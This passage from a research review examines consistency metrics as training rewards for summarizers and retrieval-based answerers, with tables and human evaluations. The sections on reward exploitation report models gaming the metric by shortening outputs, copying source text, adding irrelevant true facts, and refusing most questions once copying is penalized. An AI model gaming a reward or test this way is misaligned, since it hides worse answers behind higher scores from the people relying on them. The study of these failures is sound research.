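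The third row of the table shows the variant of QUALS that compares answers by token F1 instead of likelihood, which allows a comparison of the two as training signals. On XSum, likelihood scored 1.6 points higher on QAGS. On CNN/DailyMail, token F1 scored 0.2 points higher on QAGS, but likelihood scored 2.3 points higher on FactCC. QAGS itself compares answers by token F1, so it should favour the token F1 variant, which makes the XSum result a little more convincing. Yang and colleagues found that token F1 did better than likelihood on Fool Me Twice, but they applied a threshold to short claims, whereas ConSeq only needs a ranking of summaries.

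About half of the QAGS gain came from the selected reference summaries alone, without any bad examples. Weighting each example by its rescaled QUALS score did worse than treating all selected examples equally (31.4 on XSum and 83.5 on CNN/DailyMail).

Selecting examples by ROUGE lowered QAGS scores on both datasets, and even lowered ROUGE scores. Nan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training already optimizes ROUGE well. The articles on which the model still scores badly may be the ones with unsupported details in their reference summaries, so concentrating on them makes the model worse on other articles.

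### The human evaluation

Ten annotators with linguistic training compared ConSeq's summaries with those from ordinary training for 100 articles per dataset. Three annotators judged each pair, and the majority decided. The last column gives the p-value from a two-sided sign test that leaves out ties, which is the probability that a fair coin would split the remaining cases at least as unevenly.

| Dataset and criterion | ConSeq better | ConSeq worse | Equal | p |
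|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, factual | 18 | 9 | 73 | 0.12 |
| CNN/DailyMail, factual | 18 | 7 | 75 | 0.04 |
| XSum, informative | 22 | 9 | 69 | 0.03 |
| CNN/DailyMail, informative | 42 | 22 | 36 | 0.02 |

For factual consistency on XSum, 27 pairs had a winner, so

p = 2 × [C(27,18) + C(27,19) + … + C(27,27)] ÷ 2²⁷ = 0.12

where C(27,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 27 pairs. A result this uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight. Pooling the two datasets gives 36 wins to 16 and a p below 0.01, so there probably is a real improvement, but in about three quarters of cases the annotators saw no difference.

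Annotators' agreement on factual consistency was low, at 0.14 on XSum and 0.24 on CNN/DailyMail, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In most disagreements, one annotator answered "equal" and another preferred one of the summaries. When Nan and colleagues counted "equal" as compatible with either preference, agreement rose to 0.84 and 0.95, so annotators rarely preferred opposite summaries.

The gain in informativeness suggests that ConSeq didn't learn to leave out risky details, since that should have made its summaries less informative. Copying is harder to rule out, because Nan and colleagues don't report how much ConSeq copies. In several of their CNN/DailyMail examples, it repeats a clause from the article word for word where the ordinary model reworded it, though a few selected examples can't show how common this is. One article describes a new metro extension in Prague that has no escalator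 where passengers change to buses. The ordinary model shortened this and left out the location, while ConSeq reproduced the whole clause.

### What models exploit when the score is the reward

Later researchers have used consistency scores as direct rewards, with larger models and more stable algorithms. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) rewarded an 11-billion-parameter summarizer for the log-probability of entailment and penalized it for drifting too far from the original summarizer. On XSum, the share of summaries that the entailment model classified as entailed rose from 63.9% to 94.7%, and human raters judged a summary fully supported in 56.6% of ratings, up from 27.3%.

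The improvement was therefore real, and almost as large by human judgment as by the metric. But the final score of 94.7% was far too high. By majority vote, the raters found unsupported content in 39 of 100 summaries. In 28 of the 39, the summary had added a detail such as a name, number or job title. The entailment model had accepted most of these details, so the reward didn't penalize them and training couldn't remove them.

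Summaries also became shorter, from 21.7 to 17.7 tokens on average. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose verdict changed during training, usually to "entailed", and found that 27 had lost a detail such as a time, a place or the reason for an arrest. A much smaller summarizer, with 220 million parameters, cut its summaries to half the length of the references.

Copying is the other easy way to raise a score. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied answers based on retrieved passages, with the share of supported sentences as the reward. If ρ is the share of copied sentences, and s_c and s_a are the shares of copied and self-written sentences that count as supported, then

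reward = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a)

Copied sentences are nearly always supported, so the reward rises with ρ even if the model's own sentences don't improve. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B on the question-answering dataset ASQA. Exact match measures agreement with the expected answers.

| Training | Reward | Share of text copied | Words per answer | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
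| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| Reward alone | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 0% | 27.6 |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2 |

Every version raised the reward and gave worse answers. Penalizing one shortcut pushed the model towards another, and when the penalty was for copying, the model declined to answer most questions. The other metrics also create an incentive to copy, since a sentence copied from the evidence has a token precision of 1, and question-answer pairs generated from that sentence should also be likely given the evidence.

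Pham and colleagues got better results by rewarding single sentences. A sentence earned a reward only if the model wrote it itself, the passages supported it, and the question alone did not. Across 20 combinations of model and test collection, the error rate of sentences the model wrote itself fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%.

A third shortcut is adding irrelevant facts, which happens when the reward counts true statements in long answers. According to *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), models trained without a reward for relevance won only 36.9% to 43.5% of comparisons with the original model. Adding a relevance reward raised the win rate to 54.4%, and factual precision was still 23.1 points above the original model's. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained this method and four others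 on one 8-billion-parameter model. None improved substantially on the untrained model. They ran the 2025 method for only a tenth of its original training steps, so its failure is weak evidence against the published result. However, 36% of the biographies it produced contained facts that were supported but irrelevant.

### Training on two metrics at once

Several metrics together should be harder for a model to exploit if each misses different errors. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, tested this with two metrics that need little compute. One takes the cosine similarity between each summary sentence and the closest source sentence. The other is the entailment metric SummaC.

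A summarizer writes two very similar summaries of each document, for example its most probable and second most probable ones. The method discards the pair if the metrics rank the summaries differently, which happened for 27% to 37% of pairs. Otherwise, it trains the summarizer to prefer the higher-ranked summary. Because the method uses only the rankings, it doesn't need to weight two scores on different scales.

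The table gives AlignScore results on XSum for pairs made up of the most probable summary and the runner-up.

| Model | Before | Similarity alone | Entailment alone | Both, all pairs | Both, agreed pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 61.9 | 71.4 | 79.7 | 78.5 | 86.6 |
| GPT-J | 59.7 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 71.7 | 70.9 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 86.1 | 85.0 | 86.5 | 87.5 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | 82.5 | 81.1 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 83.0 |

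Ye and colleagues also used Reddit posts and a second way of making pairs, for 16 combinations in all. Training on a single metric lowered AlignScore in 13 of 32 runs, so relying on one metric was risky even when the model learned only from its rankings. Training on pairs the two metrics agreed on beat both single metrics in 15 of the 16 combinations. Keeping only those pairs helped less consistently, since using all pairs gave a higher score in five combinations.

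No one rated these summaries for consistency. AlignScore was not used in training, but it works much like SummaC, and Ramprasad and Wallace found that phrases without factual content can raise its scores. FactCC scores also rose, from 65.7 to 83.3 for BART-large on XSum. Nan and colleagues' BART-large had scored 23.6 on the same dataset, so the two teams probably computed FactCC differently.

Ye and colleagues left out QA-based metrics because they take a lot of computation and because they expected to need a question generator trained on each dataset. The second reason may not apply to QUALS, because Nan and colleagues used its generator on XSum without training it on XSum.

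Using several metrics together doesn't remove a bias they all share. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained summarizers on XSum with five entailment models, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, whether they used any one of the models or the average of all five. Ye and colleagues' two metrics differ more from each other, but neither penalizes missing details. GPT-4o-mini judged the summaries from before training with these metrics to be better overall in seven of eight comparisons, mainly because they contained more detail.
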